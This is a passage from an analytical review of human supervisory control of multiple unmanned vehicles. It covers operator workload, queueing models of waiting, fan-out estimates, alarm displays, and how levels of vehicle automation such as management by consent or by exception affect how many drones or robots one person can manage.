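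| Change from the previous clip | Workload, compared with no change | Accuracy, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more | same or lower | little difference |
| 2 fewer | same or higher | little difference |
| 4 more | same or lower | no clear pattern |
| 4 fewer | tended to be higher | no clear pattern |
| 8 or 12 more | little or no difference | lower |
| 8 or 12 fewer | little or no difference | higher |

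(There was only one pair of sizes 16 drones apart, so Hunt and colleagues did not show results for it.)

Hunt and colleagues conclude that small increases ease people into controlling a larger swarm, while after small decreases some of the earlier workload persists. They think that large changes startle people, which removes both effects. Participants' comments partly support this. One described relief when the swarm shrank, because they could rest for a moment after trying so hard, and another reported more stress and worse performance after a large increase. But few mentioned that small increases were easier. Surprise ratings were also low, averaging about 2.3 out of 5 for increases and 1.9 for decreases.

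A simpler explanation for the effects of small changes is that people repeat their previous rating. Someone who has just rated ten drones as a 4 may also give twelve drones a 4, because two extra drones are barely noticeable. Their rating would then be too low after an increase and too high after a decrease, which matches the results. A large change is obvious and would prompt a fresh judgement. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from workload that actually lingers.

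The idea of a mental reset also seems to have come after the data. In a preprint from April 2026, Hunt and colleagues hypothesized that larger jumps would shift workload further from its usual level. In the published version, they predicted the opposite, that large jumps would return workload to that level, which is what they found. The reset is therefore better treated as a new idea to test than as a successful prediction.

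The evidence is also limited because the samples are small and the paper presents its main results as graphs, without significance tests. Seven seconds with a larger swarm is very different from an hour of overload. Participants had nothing to control, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more of their time giving drones tasks and dealing with new problems.

If the effects carry over to real missions, a rating taken at a fixed team size could mislead. Suppose an operator rates the workload of twelve drones at 4 when the number is constant, but at 4.5 just after it has dropped from fourteen. Software that removes two drones whenever the rating exceeds 4.2 would cut the team from fourteen to twelve, receive a rating of 4.5 and remove two more, although the operator would soon have been comfortable with twelve.

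After a jump of eight or more drones, people rated their workload about the same as in a steady swarm of that size, but they were less accurate. Software that relied on ratings would not detect this drop in accuracy, which could be more dangerous than the opposite mistake.

Workload can also change a lot while the team stays the same size. *GURU* (2026) recounts field exercises with 100 robots in which one supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. A single questionnaire at the end of a mission would hide such peaks in one overall score. This is one reason researchers have tried measuring workload through heart rate, pupil size, brain activity and utilization.

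Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add drones in small steps and to use larger changes to clear any lingering workload. Their results support large changes only when drones are removed, because large increases made people less accurate. Adding drones in small steps is plausible advice, but it goes beyond the experiment, which measured the effect of one small step at a time and did not compare a gradual build-up over several clips with a single jump to the same size. Hunt and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Devlin and others in which people controlling drones performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed level, so a constant workload is not necessarily ideal.

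## Event arrival rate, waiting and unnoticed problems

In most experiments with larger teams, operators had more events to handle as well as more vehicles. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets researchers calculate how much waiting the extra events would cause by themselves. The calculation treats the operator as a single server who deals with one vehicle at a time while any others that need help wait in a queue.

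### The operator as a single server

As before, utilization is N × λ × s, the team's event rate (N × λ) times the mean handling time (s). Suppose each vehicle needs help once every 300 seconds on average and each event takes 30 seconds to handle. Four vehicles then keep the operator busy 40% of the time. Some vehicles still have to wait, even though the operator is idle for more than half the mission, because real events bunch together. No vehicle would have to wait if the events came at even intervals and all took equally long.

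The simplest model assumes that events arrive at random and that handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). The average time a vehicle spends in the queue before the operator gets to it is then

mean queueing time = s × utilization / (1 − utilization).

| Vehicles | Time between events, per vehicle | Utilization | Mean queueing time |
|---|---|---|---|
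| 4 | 300 s | 40% | 20 s |
| 7 | 300 s | 70% | 70 s |
| 9 | 300 s | 90% | 270 s |
| 8 | 600 s | 40% | 20 s |

Going from four vehicles to seven adds 50 seconds of waiting, and going from seven to nine adds another 200. A busy operator has little idle time to clear a backlog, so the next cluster of events often arrives before the last one is handled. Eight vehicles that each produce events at half the rate wait no longer than four, because under this model's assumptions, vehicles affect waiting only through the events they produce. Real operators may find eight vehicles harder to keep track of.

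Close to full utilization, small errors in the inputs change the predicted waits a lot. With seven vehicles, events that are 20% more frequent raise the mean wait from 70 seconds to 158, and handling times that are 20% longer raise it to 189. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) also found, in a far more detailed simulation, that errors in handling time distorted the waits more than equal errors in the time between events. The waits also depend on how much handling times vary. If every event took exactly 30 seconds, all the waits in the table would be half as long.

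### When a waiting vehicle raises no new events

With nine vehicles, the formula implies that on average nine events are waiting or being handled. The whole team would usually be at a standstill, yet it would still produce a new problem every 33 seconds. This can't be right for most robots, because a robot stuck in a doorway can't run into new trouble until the operator frees it.

Sycara and Lewis therefore find it more realistic to use a closed queueing model, in which the arrival of new events depends on when the operator deals with the old ones. The table below applies such a model to the same vehicles. Each vehicle now runs for an average of 300 seconds after the operator has helped it before it needs help again, and it produces nothing while it waits.

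| Vehicles | Mean queueing time, events keep coming | Mean queueing time, no new events while waiting | Utilization, no new events while waiting | Vehicles working, no new events while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 s | 10 s | 35% | 3.5 |
| 7 | 70 s | 25 s | 59% | 5.9 |
| 9 | 270 s | 41 s | 73% | 7.3 |
| 12 | grows without limit | 79 s | 88% | 8.8 |

Waiting grows more slowly because each delay also holds back new work, but this eases the pressure on the operator only by leaving vehicles idle. The number of working vehicles still rises with team size and approaches ten, so queueing alone would make performance level off. It can't explain why operators in the victim search found fewer victims with twelve robots than with eight.

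(In the closed model, eight vehicles with half the event rate wait about 13 seconds, slightly longer than the 10 seconds for four. One stopped vehicle reduces the flow of new events less when seven others are still running.)

Many missions combine both kinds of event. In Nehme's simulation, a vehicle waiting for someone to examine its picture does not produce another picture, but a new threat area can still appear across its path. Real waits should therefore fall between the two columns.

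### Four UAVs with seven or thirteen changes of plan

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, changed the event rate without changing the number of vehicles. Twelve people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated UAVs attacking air defences. The UAVs flew themselves and started with a complete plan of routes and targets. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, in an order that varied between participants. One session had seven unexpected events that forced the operator to change the plan, and the other had thirteen.

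The researchers divided the time that UAVs spent waiting into three parts:

- waiting during interaction, from the moment the operator selected a UAV until they had given it a solution
- waiting in the queue, while the operator was busy with another UAV and then moved straight on to this one
- waiting unnoticed, when a UAV needed attention but the operator did nothing about it and was not busy with anything else.

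Waiting in the queue and waiting unnoticed both rose significantly with thirteen events, but waiting during interaction did not. This is roughly what one would expect if each problem took about as long to solve as before but problems coincided more often. Extra vehicles can't have caused the increase, since there were always four UAVs.

Averaged over both sessions, waiting during interaction came to 82 seconds, waiting in the queue to 35 seconds, and waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem to 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting at the low event rate and 72% at the high one. A queueing model of this mission would have covered only the 35 seconds spent in the queue.

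The unnoticed share may be somewhat too high, because the software inferred it from inactivity. An operator who spent 20 seconds working out what to do before acting could not be told apart from one who hadn't noticed the problem. In some clear cases, though, operators forgot to order an attack and left a UAV circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

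Each participant also had one of four kinds of decision support for the schedule of attacks, which Cummings and Mitchell describe in detail in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. One group had a table of times and targets, and another had the same information as a coloured timeline. A third group's timeline also highlighted upcoming periods of high workload and recommended changes to reduce that workload. For the last group, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

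The recommendations seem to have backfired. At the high event rate, UAVs in the group with recommendations waited significantly longer in the queue than those in the last group, and they also waited longer unnoticed. Operators could ask to move a target's deadline, and those with recommendations kept asking in pursuit of a perfect schedule. Following a recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another. The software was meant to prevent overload but gave operators a new task they could repeat endlessly. An operator's event rate therefore includes work they create for themselves.

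### Fan-out with waiting included

The original fan-out equation, NT / IT + 1, assumes that the operator helps each vehicle as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added wait time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

Here WT is the time a vehicle spends in the queue plus the time it spends unnoticed, since IT already includes waiting during interaction. With a neglect time of 300 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, fan-out is 11 without waiting. If each vehicle also waits 20 seconds in the queue and 50 seconds unnoticed, fan-out drops to 300 / (30 + 20 + 50) + 1 = 4.

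With the waits measured at the high event rate, the corrected estimates were 36% to 67% lower than the original ones, depending on the decision support. The drop was 36% for the group whose UAVs armed and fired by themselves, so even these operators lost a good deal of capacity to problems they had not noticed. The corrected formula, unlike the original, indicated that operators with recommendations could not effectively control even their four UAVs.

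The estimates were bound to fall, because adding anything to the denominator lowers the result. The finding is the size of the drop, which is based on only three people per kind of decision support. Unnoticed waiting averaged 264 seconds with a standard deviation of 240, so one inattentive person could have changed a group's estimate considerably. Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalising from so few participants and from one task.

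A second problem is that wait time depends on the size of the team. Waits measured with four vehicles don't reveal how long vehicles would wait in a team of eight. In the closed queueing model above, the corrected formula gives a fan-out of 8.6 if one measures the waits with four vehicles, 5.2 with nine and 3.8 with twelve, although the vehicles and the operator are the same. (They stayed steadier in the maze experiment only because neglect time also grew with team size.)

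Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction, but even that may be too strong. The formula puts the limit below four vehicles, yet in the closed model a team of twelve keeps 8.8 vehicles working at any moment, more than any smaller team. The formula is better understood as a measure of how much each vehicle depends on the operator. The harm from waiting is a separate matter and depends on what the vehicle is doing. A one-minute wait only delays a ground robot, but a UAV heading for a missile battery may be destroyed in that time.

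### Simulations with separate inputs for events and vehicles

A computer simulation can change the number of vehicles and the number of events independently, which few experiments with people have done. Nehme's simulation treats the operator as a single server and has a separate stream for each type of event. Some streams belong to a particular vehicle, such as pictures that need examining. Others come from the surroundings, such as new threat areas, or from the operator, who may decide to improve a route that was already acceptable. An analyst can therefore make threats more frequent without adding a vehicle.

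Nehme compared the simulation with results from 74 online participants. Each supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes and looked for objects in the pictures the vehicles sent back. One group had five fast aircraft, a second had three fast aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles, and a third had two of each and a high-altitude aircraft that needed only a click when it arrived. The group with five fast aircraft therefore had the most work.

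People with five fast aircraft were the busiest. They found a significantly smaller share of the possible targets than the second group, and their vehicles waited longer than those of the third. As in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, a faster pace hurt performance with no change in team size. The evidence is less clear here because the groups also had different types of vehicles. The third group was the least busy but did not score higher than the second.

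The simulation reproduced the average results of all three groups well but was less accurate at predicting one group from another. Using data from the second group, it underestimated how busy the third would be. People in the third group had more time and spent longer on each search, 27.6 seconds on average compared with 24.4. Handling time is therefore not a fixed property of the task, although queueing formulas assume it is.

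The same can happen with the event rate. When Nehme applied the simulation to earlier data from the maze mission, it matched most results but underestimated how busy operators with two robots were, because it left out some of the extra work they created for themselves. Comparisons of small and large teams will therefore tend to understate how much the necessary work grew.

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme modelled the maze mission in much the same way as Crandall and Cummings did in 2007, separating how operators choose the next robot from how they work on it. This is useful because extra vehicles could affect that choice without affecting anything else. In their experiment, 64 people ran the maze mission with two to eight robots, with or without software that helped find cities or assign destinations.

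The model matched the number of objects collected almost exactly but slightly overestimated how many robots the larger teams lost. The researchers attribute the overestimate to the operators' choices. Operators sometimes had to pick the right robot at the right moment to save it before the maze blew up, and the number of possible situations grows so fast with team size that the data covered few of them. The researchers also built a separate model for each team size, so the good fit does not show that the models could predict the effect of adding robots.

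### The evidence for a limit at 70%

A common rule is that operators perform markedly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell repeat this rule and cite three studies, including the missile experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, but they did not test it in their own experiment.

In the queueing formula, the mean wait rises smoothly with utilization, with no threshold at 70%. With 30-second events, it is 45 seconds at 60% utilization, 70 seconds at 70% and 120 seconds at 80%. An operator whose vehicles can safely wait two minutes might manage at 80%, while one whose vehicles can wait only 30 seconds would be in difficulty at 50%. A sharp decline at 70% in every task would need some other cause, such as operators failing to notice problems once they are that busy.

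Nehme's simulation adds a delay before the operator notices a problem, and this delay is longest when the operator is either very busy or nearly idle. The idea comes from an old finding in psychology that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal. In the version fitted to the maze data, the delay was zero between 30% and 70% utilization. Nehme had fixed those two boundaries and adjusted only the size of the delay to fit the data, so the model's success is weak support for the 70% figure.

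There is better evidence that very busy operators notice problems later. In an experiment with 74 people, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that higher utilization went with longer delays due to inattention. Including this relationship made their simulation more accurate, both for the teams they had observed and for other mixes of vehicles. However, this is a correlation, and people who work slowly would be busy more of the time and get to each problem later even if being busy did not make anyone less attentive.

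The 2007 maze experiment is evidence against a universal limit. Operators were already above 70% utilization with two robots, yet total performance kept rising up to six robots while performance per robot fell. A rule about "degraded performance" has to specify whether it means total performance or performance per robot.

Utilization also depends on what the researchers count as work. The figures from Nehme's experiment leave out time spent watching the screen and much of the time people spent deciding where to send a vehicle next, because the log did not always show when a decision began. Including that decision time in the simulation brought the operator close to 100% with about nine vehicles. The same person could be above 70% in a study that counts decisions and below it in one that counts only mouse actions. The 70% figure is reasonable as a rough allowance for bad moments when planning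 a team, but it is not an established threshold.

### Alarms and ordered requests

If most waiting comes from problems nobody has noticed, robots that report their own problems should help. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* (Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 2014) brings together two experiments that tested this in a search for victims. The robots followed preset routes and broke down at set points, where the operator had to steer them to the next waypoint. Between breakdowns, operators watched the cameras and marked victims on a map.

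In the first experiment, 30 people supervised six robots with three displays. One had no alarms. Another listed every robot in trouble and let the operator choose. The third showed one request at a time, oldest first, and the next appeared once the operator had dealt with the current one. All the breakdowns were equally difficult, so the order should not have mattered.

With the full list, people noticed breakdowns sooner than without alarms and marked victims faster after selecting a robot, but they did not find more victims or cover more ground. The display that chose for them was less useful than the full list, and robots went unattended for longer with it than with no alarms.

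The second experiment used eight robots and breakdowns that took different lengths of time to fix, which allowed the researchers to test a rule from queueing theory called shortest job first. Suppose one robot needs 60 seconds of help and another needs 10. If the operator helps the first robot first, the second waits 60 seconds. If the operator reverses the order, the first robot waits only 10 seconds. The total work is the same, but the average wait falls from 30 seconds to 5.

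People fixed more breakdowns with the shortest-first display than when requests appeared in order of arrival. They fixed about as many with the full list, from which they could choose freely, but they missed more of the victims that appeared on camera and felt more frustrated. Again, the displays made no difference to the number of victims found or the area covered.

Sycara and Lewis conclude from these results that a system can effectively direct an operator's attention to individual robots, while Lewis and colleagues conclude that the experiments failed to confirm that this is possible without a loss of efficiency. The second conclusion fits the results better, because shortest job first only matched free choice, when it should have clearly outperformed it unless people were already following that rule.

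Lewis and colleagues suspected that the system made people jump between distant robots, whose surroundings they then had to relearn. The first experiment did not support this, because successive robots were about equally far apart whether people chose from the list or took the next request. People may also choose a good moment to switch when they are free to, and lose that advantage when a display chooses for them.

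The maze mission gave a similar result. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a report with the same title as the later paper, Crandall and Cummings (2008) used their simulation to calculate which robots the operator should help at each stage. The simulation predicted that people who followed this advice would lose far fewer robots. Twelve people then ran teams of eight robots in three ways: they chose the robots themselves, saw the recommended ones highlighted, or clicked "Next" and got the robot the system picked.

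Scores did not differ significantly, though they were lowest when the system chose the robot. In that condition, people spent about 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction, apparently because they had to work out what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. This is a tenth of a typical interaction in the earlier maze experiment, a considerable delay for someone who is already busy nearly all the time. When the system only highlighted its recommendations, people's choices matched them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% when the recommendations were hidden.

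Each of these experiments used a single team size, so none shows whether alarms or ordered requests reduce the fall in performance per robot as teams grow. Researchers would have to test the same displays, with and without the aid, on both a small and a large team. Alarms would plausibly help more in a large team, where there are more robots to check, but a better alarm doesn't help an operator who already knows about every problem and lacks the time to handle them all.

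### What extra vehicles add at a constant event rate

An operator has more to do with twelve vehicles than with four, even if the twelve produce no more events in total. A simple queueing model would not show this difference.

Monitoring takes longer as the number of vehicles rises. If checking a vehicle takes 5 seconds, a full round takes 20 seconds with four vehicles and 60 seconds with twelve. A vehicle that fails without an alarm would then wait an average of about 10 seconds with four vehicles, or 30 seconds with twelve, before the operator looks at it. Real delays would be longer because operators do more than check vehicles.

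Selecting the next vehicle may also take longer when there are more to compare. The time lost to switching should rise less. If events occur at random across vehicles, the next one concerns a different vehicle 75% of the time with four vehicles and 92% with twelve. The operator must switch somewhat more often, and may remember less about a vehicle they haven't dealt with for a long time.

Small additions of this kind can noticeably lengthen the queue. If finding and recalling the right vehicle adds 5 seconds to each 30-second event, the mean wait in the first queueing model rises from 20 seconds to 31, even though events arrive no more often.

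The maze mission suggests that poor choices can also make a larger team perform worse. Crandall and Cummings point out that operators with eight robots could have left two outside and done as well as with six. Some did, but on average operators sent more than six into the maze within the first minute. In the last minute they were busy rerouting robots still inside.

No experiment fully isolates the effect of the number of vehicles, but a few come close. In the NASA simulation by Monk and colleagues, pilots' reaction times to single traffic conflicts stayed steady as the number of aircraft rose, which suggests that extra vehicles add little delay when an alarm points out the problem. The result is more convincing because the pilots' other work increased with the number of aircraft and should have slowed their reactions.

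By contrast, in the 2006 experiment by Galster, Knott and Brown, people did worse with more UAVs even though the researchers varied the number of targets separately. This is the best sign that adding vehicles itself worsens performance. However, the reviews that describe the experiment do not make clear whether other tasks, such as checking routes, also increased with the number of UAVs.

### One or several operators with many aircraft

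More recently, researchers at NASA kept the number of aircraft constant and varied how many needed help at once. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (2023), analysed an experiment in which one pilot supervised twelve simulated delivery drones over San Diego. Twice in each 15-minute run, part of the airspace closed without warning, for example because of a fire. Each closure affected two or four drones, which the pilot had to reroute. In half the runs, software suggested the new routes.

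Such a closure breaks the assumption that events arrive independently. If rerouting takes 30 seconds per drone and two drones need it at the same moment, they wait 15 seconds on average. If four need it, they wait 45 seconds on average and the last one waits 90. These waits occur even if the pilot has been idle for the previous ten minutes. A team whose average utilization looks manageable may therefore fail when several events arrive at once, and operators of aircraft that share a corridor should expect this to happen.

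Chandarana and colleagues used data from ten pilots to predict whether a workload rating would be above or below the middle value. The best models were right about 75% of the time for mental demand, 76% for effort, 66% for time pressure and 64% for frustration, compared with about half the time for guessing. The time until the pilot sent the first new route helped predict all four ratings, while the number of affected drones appeared only in the best model for effort.

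The figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tried every combination of seven measures and reported the most accurate one for each rating, using the same few pilots throughout. Because of pandemic restrictions, pilots could not touch the controls and spoke their commands to a researcher, who carried them out. Delays in sending a route therefore partly reflect how well the pilot and researcher worked together.

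NASA eventually plans to have several operators manage a shared pool of aircraft. In the experiment, each pilot played one of several operators who had their own drones and worked under a fleet manager. Chandarana and colleagues propose that software could detect when one operator is overloaded and suggest handing some drones to a colleague.

In theory, sharing vehicles between operators can greatly reduce waiting. In the first queueing model, when one operator controls seven vehicles, each vehicle waits 70 seconds on average. If two operators share fourteen vehicles and whoever is free takes the next event, the wait falls to 29 seconds, because one operator no longer sits idle while the other has a backlog. But an operator who receives an unfamiliar vehicle has to find out what it was doing. If this adds just 6 seconds to each event, the average wait rises to 86 seconds, which is longer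 than without sharing.

Experiments on how team structure and event rate together affect performance are still scarce. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Mekdeci and Cummings (2009) varied both the structure of a team with several operators and the time between outside events. Their simulation reproduced the results in all four combinations, but they considered the data insufficient to trust its predictions. Handing over single vehicles during an overload seems riskier than sharing a pool of vehicles from the start, because the overloaded operator has no time to explain the situation.

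## How vehicle autonomy moves the limit

Vehicle autonomy can reduce an operator's work by making each vehicle need help less often or by shortening the time each request takes to handle. A planner that steers a robot around obstacles reduces the number of requests, while software that works out a new route for the operator to approve reduces the time spent on each one.

Either change lets one person serve more vehicles, but they affect waiting differently. Suppose eight vehicles each need help every 300 seconds on average, for 30 seconds at a time. The simplest queueing model, in which events keep arriving at random, gives these results:

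| Change | Utilization | Mean queueing time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 120 s |
| Half as many requests | 40% | 20 s |
| Each request takes half as long | 40% | 10 s |

Both changes halve the operator's work, but with shorter handling each vehicle also waits less for the ones ahead of it.

The gain is smaller if the software takes over only the easy requests. Suppose half of all requests take 10 seconds and the other half take 50. Software that handles all the short ones halves the number of requests but removes only a sixth of the work.

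Automation can even increase the time an operator spends handling each vehicle. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an experiment in which people supervised one or three simulated UAVs with three levels of automation for rerouting. Rerouting took longer when automation was high because people spent time checking the suggestions of an imperfect aid.

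Operators spend part of the handling time getting their bearings after switching vehicles. Ruff and Calhoun also report a test of software that moved between UAV cameras by zooming out to a computer-generated view from about 12,000 feet and then down to the second aircraft, rather than cutting straight to the new picture. This delayed the picture by several seconds, but people made better decisions about where to point the camera. The results favoured letting operators control the overview themselves rather than automating the whole transition.

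### Movement, navigation and mission decisions

Automating movement lets one person control several aircraft but doesn't determine whether the limit is four or twelve. Automating navigation removes recurring requests to the operator, which is why fan-out was much higher for the route-planning robots in Olsen and Wood's maze races. Mission decisions, such as whether to attack a target, can take longer than navigation and do more harm if they are wrong.

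*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compares how far earlier studies had automated each of these jobs. Besides the studies already described, it includes two experiments by Ruff and others with up to four UAVs, a 2006 study by Lewis and others of munitions that search for their own targets, and a 1997 air traffic control study by Hilburn and others. The table simplifies the comparison's six grades of automation. "Options" means the software offers a choice of actions, and "full" means it decides and acts without the operator. Software handled basic movement control in every case.

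| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAVs steered by hand | none | none | 1 |
| UAVs with autopilot | consent | none | 2 |
| UAVs steered by hand, with sound alerts | none | consent | 2 |
| UAVs in Ruff's two experiments | consent or exception | consent | 4 |
| Dunlap's combat UAVs | consent | consent | 4 |
| Combat UAVs attacking air defences | consent | options or consent | 5 |
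| Search munitions | full | consent or exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | exception | – | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | full | consent | 12 |

The number of vehicles an operator controls rises fairly steadily as navigation becomes more automated. The link with the automation of mission decisions is much weaker, since operators who approved the software's proposals controlled anywhere from two to twelve vehicles. Cummings and colleagues nevertheless saw the number rise with both kinds of automation, and noted that it reached eight to twelve only where either navigation or mission decisions involved management by exception. By their own grading, though, Ruff's UAVs also had some management by exception, and the number stayed at four.

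Even the pattern for navigation is only suggestive. Cummings and colleagues assigned the grades, which they call approximate, after other researchers had designed the studies for other purposes. The studies also had no common measure of effective control, and the jobs differed in ways unrelated to software. A missile flies fast and doesn't return, so its operator has little time or fuel to do more than choose a target. This may be partly why one operator can manage twelve missiles.

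Not all the numbers in the last column are limits, either. Ruff's experiments tested no more than four UAVs, so they can't show that a fifth would have been too many. The same is true of the figure of two UAVs with autopilot. Dunlap tested up to eight but settled on four for the final design, and the figure of five combat UAVs is an estimate based on a cost model. The search munitions were supposed to divide targets among themselves, which no munition in service could yet do. The missile study is one of the few in which operators tried a larger team and did worse with it.

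Unlike this table, an experiment can separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of the task if the same people do the same job with different numbers of vehicles and levels of automation.

### Approving proposals or vetoing them

In a 2002 study, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise one, two or four simulated UAVs that attacked targets. Participants controlled the UAVs manually, used software that proposed actions for their approval (management by consent), or used software that acted unless they vetoed it (management by exception). The software's advice was either always right or right 95% of the time.

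According to Chen and colleagues, management by consent gave the best results overall. Operators destroyed the most targets per missile fired, and their UAVs took the fewest hits. Their situation awareness was also highest under management by consent and lowest under management by exception. Having to approve each action probably made them look at it, and with no more than four UAVs they had time to do so. The measure may also have favoured consent, under which nothing happens without approval, because targets per missile penalises a wasted shot but not a target left alone.

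Unreliable advice made consent more tiring. When one suggestion in twenty was wrong, operators who had to approve them reported more workload than those who could only veto, because they double-checked. Their trust also depended on the number of aircraft. With perfect advice, it rose as they received more UAVs. With 95% reliability, it fell under both consent and exception. That is a problem for anyone hoping that automation will make larger teams manageable, because distrust leads to more checking just as there is less time for it. (An aid that is right 95% of the time is still a good one. Wickens and Dixon, who pooled the results of earlier experiments, found that aids became worse than no aid at a reliability of about 70%.)

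The advantage of consent did not reappear in 2004, when Ruff and others gave people two or four UAVs and software that proposed new routes and identified targets. Chen and colleagues report that consent was not significantly better than exception, and Cummings and Mitchell also report no difference. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* cites both experiments as showing that consent was superior, which seems to be true only of the first. People in the second hardly used the automation, even under time pressure, so the experiment was a weak test of either arrangement.

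Management by exception did better in the experiment that Cummings and Mitchell used to study waiting, in which people controlled four UAVs and faced seven or thirteen unexpected events. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report the overall scores in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. The scores rewarded people for destroying the right targets and inspecting the damage, and penalised them for attacking the wrong ones. With seven events, the four kinds of decision support made no significant difference. With thirteen, people whose software armed and fired by itself unless vetoed scored significantly higher than people whose software recommended schedule changes, but not significantly higher than people with a plain timeline or table.

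The number of events may explain why consent won in one experiment and exception in the other. Suppose the software makes 40 proposals in a 30-minute mission, 95% of them right, and the operator needs 10 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes less than seven minutes and stops the two wrong ones, so consent works well. With 360 proposals, checking would take an hour, so the operator could check only half of them even with no other work. The 180 unchecked proposals would include about 171 right ones and 9 wrong ones. The software would carry out all of these under exception and none under consent, so exception gives the better result unless a wrong action does more than 19 times as much harm as leaving out a right one.

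More vehicles usually mean more proposals for the operator to review, which favours management by exception, where the automation acts unless the operator vetoes it. This approach is less suitable when a mistake could cause more harm, so Cummings and Mitchell consider it better suited to reconnaissance than to releasing weapons.

Airline pilots seem to weigh the choice in much the same way. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, most preferred consent in normal conditions but exception when time was short, the workload was high, or little depended on the task. In a later simulation by the same researchers, pilots who were short of time often approved a proposal without noticing that it conflicted with something else, especially when the software did more than they expected. An overloaded operator may therefore approve a wrong action instead of leaving it undone, which removes the main advantage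 of consent.

Event load is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In Ruff's 2004 experiment, time pressure raised workload under exception but not under consent, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Watching several veto deadlines run out may itself be stressful. The experiment by Mitchell and colleagues was not a clean comparison of approving with vetoing, because the software also did a different job for each group. One group got scheduling advice and still had to arm and fire every weapon by hand, while the other no longer had to. Each group had only three people.

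Operators using management by exception also seemed to understand the current situation better than the other groups. But Mitchell and colleagues measured this partly by how long UAVs circled at their targets because the operator had lost track of them. Software that fires on time prevents such circling whether or not the operator is paying attention.

During each session, messages told operators that certain targets were no longer to be attacked. Across all groups, operators destroyed seven such targets in the sessions with thirteen events and one in the sessions with seven events. The groups using management by exception and the plain table made more of these errors than the other two groups. The difference was not significant, which is unsurprising with only eight errors in total.

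### Twenty-four robots that plan their own routes

Robots with automated navigation usually drive without needing the operator's consent. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of automation with 30 pairs of people, with each pair sharing control of 24 simulated rescue robots for 25 minutes. Half the pairs set waypoints by hand. The other half had robots that planned their own paths, choosing places expected to reveal the most about unexplored parts of the map and avoiding places where another robot was heading. These pairs only had to look for victims and to free robots that got stuck.

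| Measure (average per pair) | Waypoints set by hand | Automatic path planning |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Area explored | 639 m² | 730 m² |
| Error in marking victims' positions | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Times a victim left the picture unmarked | 43 | 70 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 18.6 s | 31.4 s |

All these differences were significant. The planner used laser scans without factoring in what the cameras would see, so it could have produced poor views of the rooms. Any such loss was smaller than the gain from keeping the robots moving. When pairs entered waypoints by hand, some robots got only one set in the whole session.

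The average area explored grew by 14% and the average number of victims found by 29%, which suggests that the larger area accounts for only about half of the extra victims. The other half could be chance, or people may have searched better when they didn't have to navigate. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole increase to the larger area, because the number of victims found per square metre did not differ significantly. In another condition, where each person had their own 12 robots, those with automatic planning found 22% more victims per square metre explored.

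The last two rows of the table are the evidence for weaker situation awareness. Operators whose robots planned their own paths let more victims pass unmarked and took much longer to mark a victim after selecting a robot. They had not chosen where the robot went, so they may have first had to work out where it was. *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (Lewis, Lee and colleagues, 2011) likewise concludes that automatic planning improved performance but may weaken situation awareness.

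Neither measure is conclusive. Robots that never stop bring more victims into view, and the same victim can be counted as missed each time it leaves the picture. At the density that Wang and colleagues give for the building, 730 square metres would hold only about 21 victims, so most of the 70 misses must have been repeats. The longer marking time came with more accurate marks, so operators may have spent some of it taking extra care.

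Eight of the 15 pairs with automatic planning managed all the robots jointly. Three of the 15 pairs who set waypoints by hand did the same, but most of those 15 divided the robots between them. Pairs who worked jointly found more victims and marked them more accurately, but also missed more victims. Since the pairs chose how to work, teamwork could explain part of the apparent effect of automation, or the automation may have made joint work easier.

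These experiments show that autonomy raises output at one team size, but not how far it moves the limit, because there were always 12 robots per person. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) used the same ratio. It compared pairs sharing 24 hand-guided robots with pairs who had 12 each. The pairs who split the robots explored slightly more but found no more victims.

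### Estimating the limit from one robot

In *Plan or not* (2014), route and task planning raised the estimated fan-out from 1.66 to 2.30. Nineteen volunteers each worked with one simulated humanoid robot for 20 minutes, reporting the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible. A minute into the search, the volunteers learned which doors might be blocked, but the robot did not have this information. In spare moments during the search, they solved puzzles about three-dimensional shapes.

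After each action, the robot listed what it could do next and gave the person ten seconds to choose. A robot without a planner then kept waiting. A robot with a planner highlighted the best next step and carried it out if nobody objected, which is management by exception. The two fan-out figures mean that the robots took up about 60% and 43% of a person's time.

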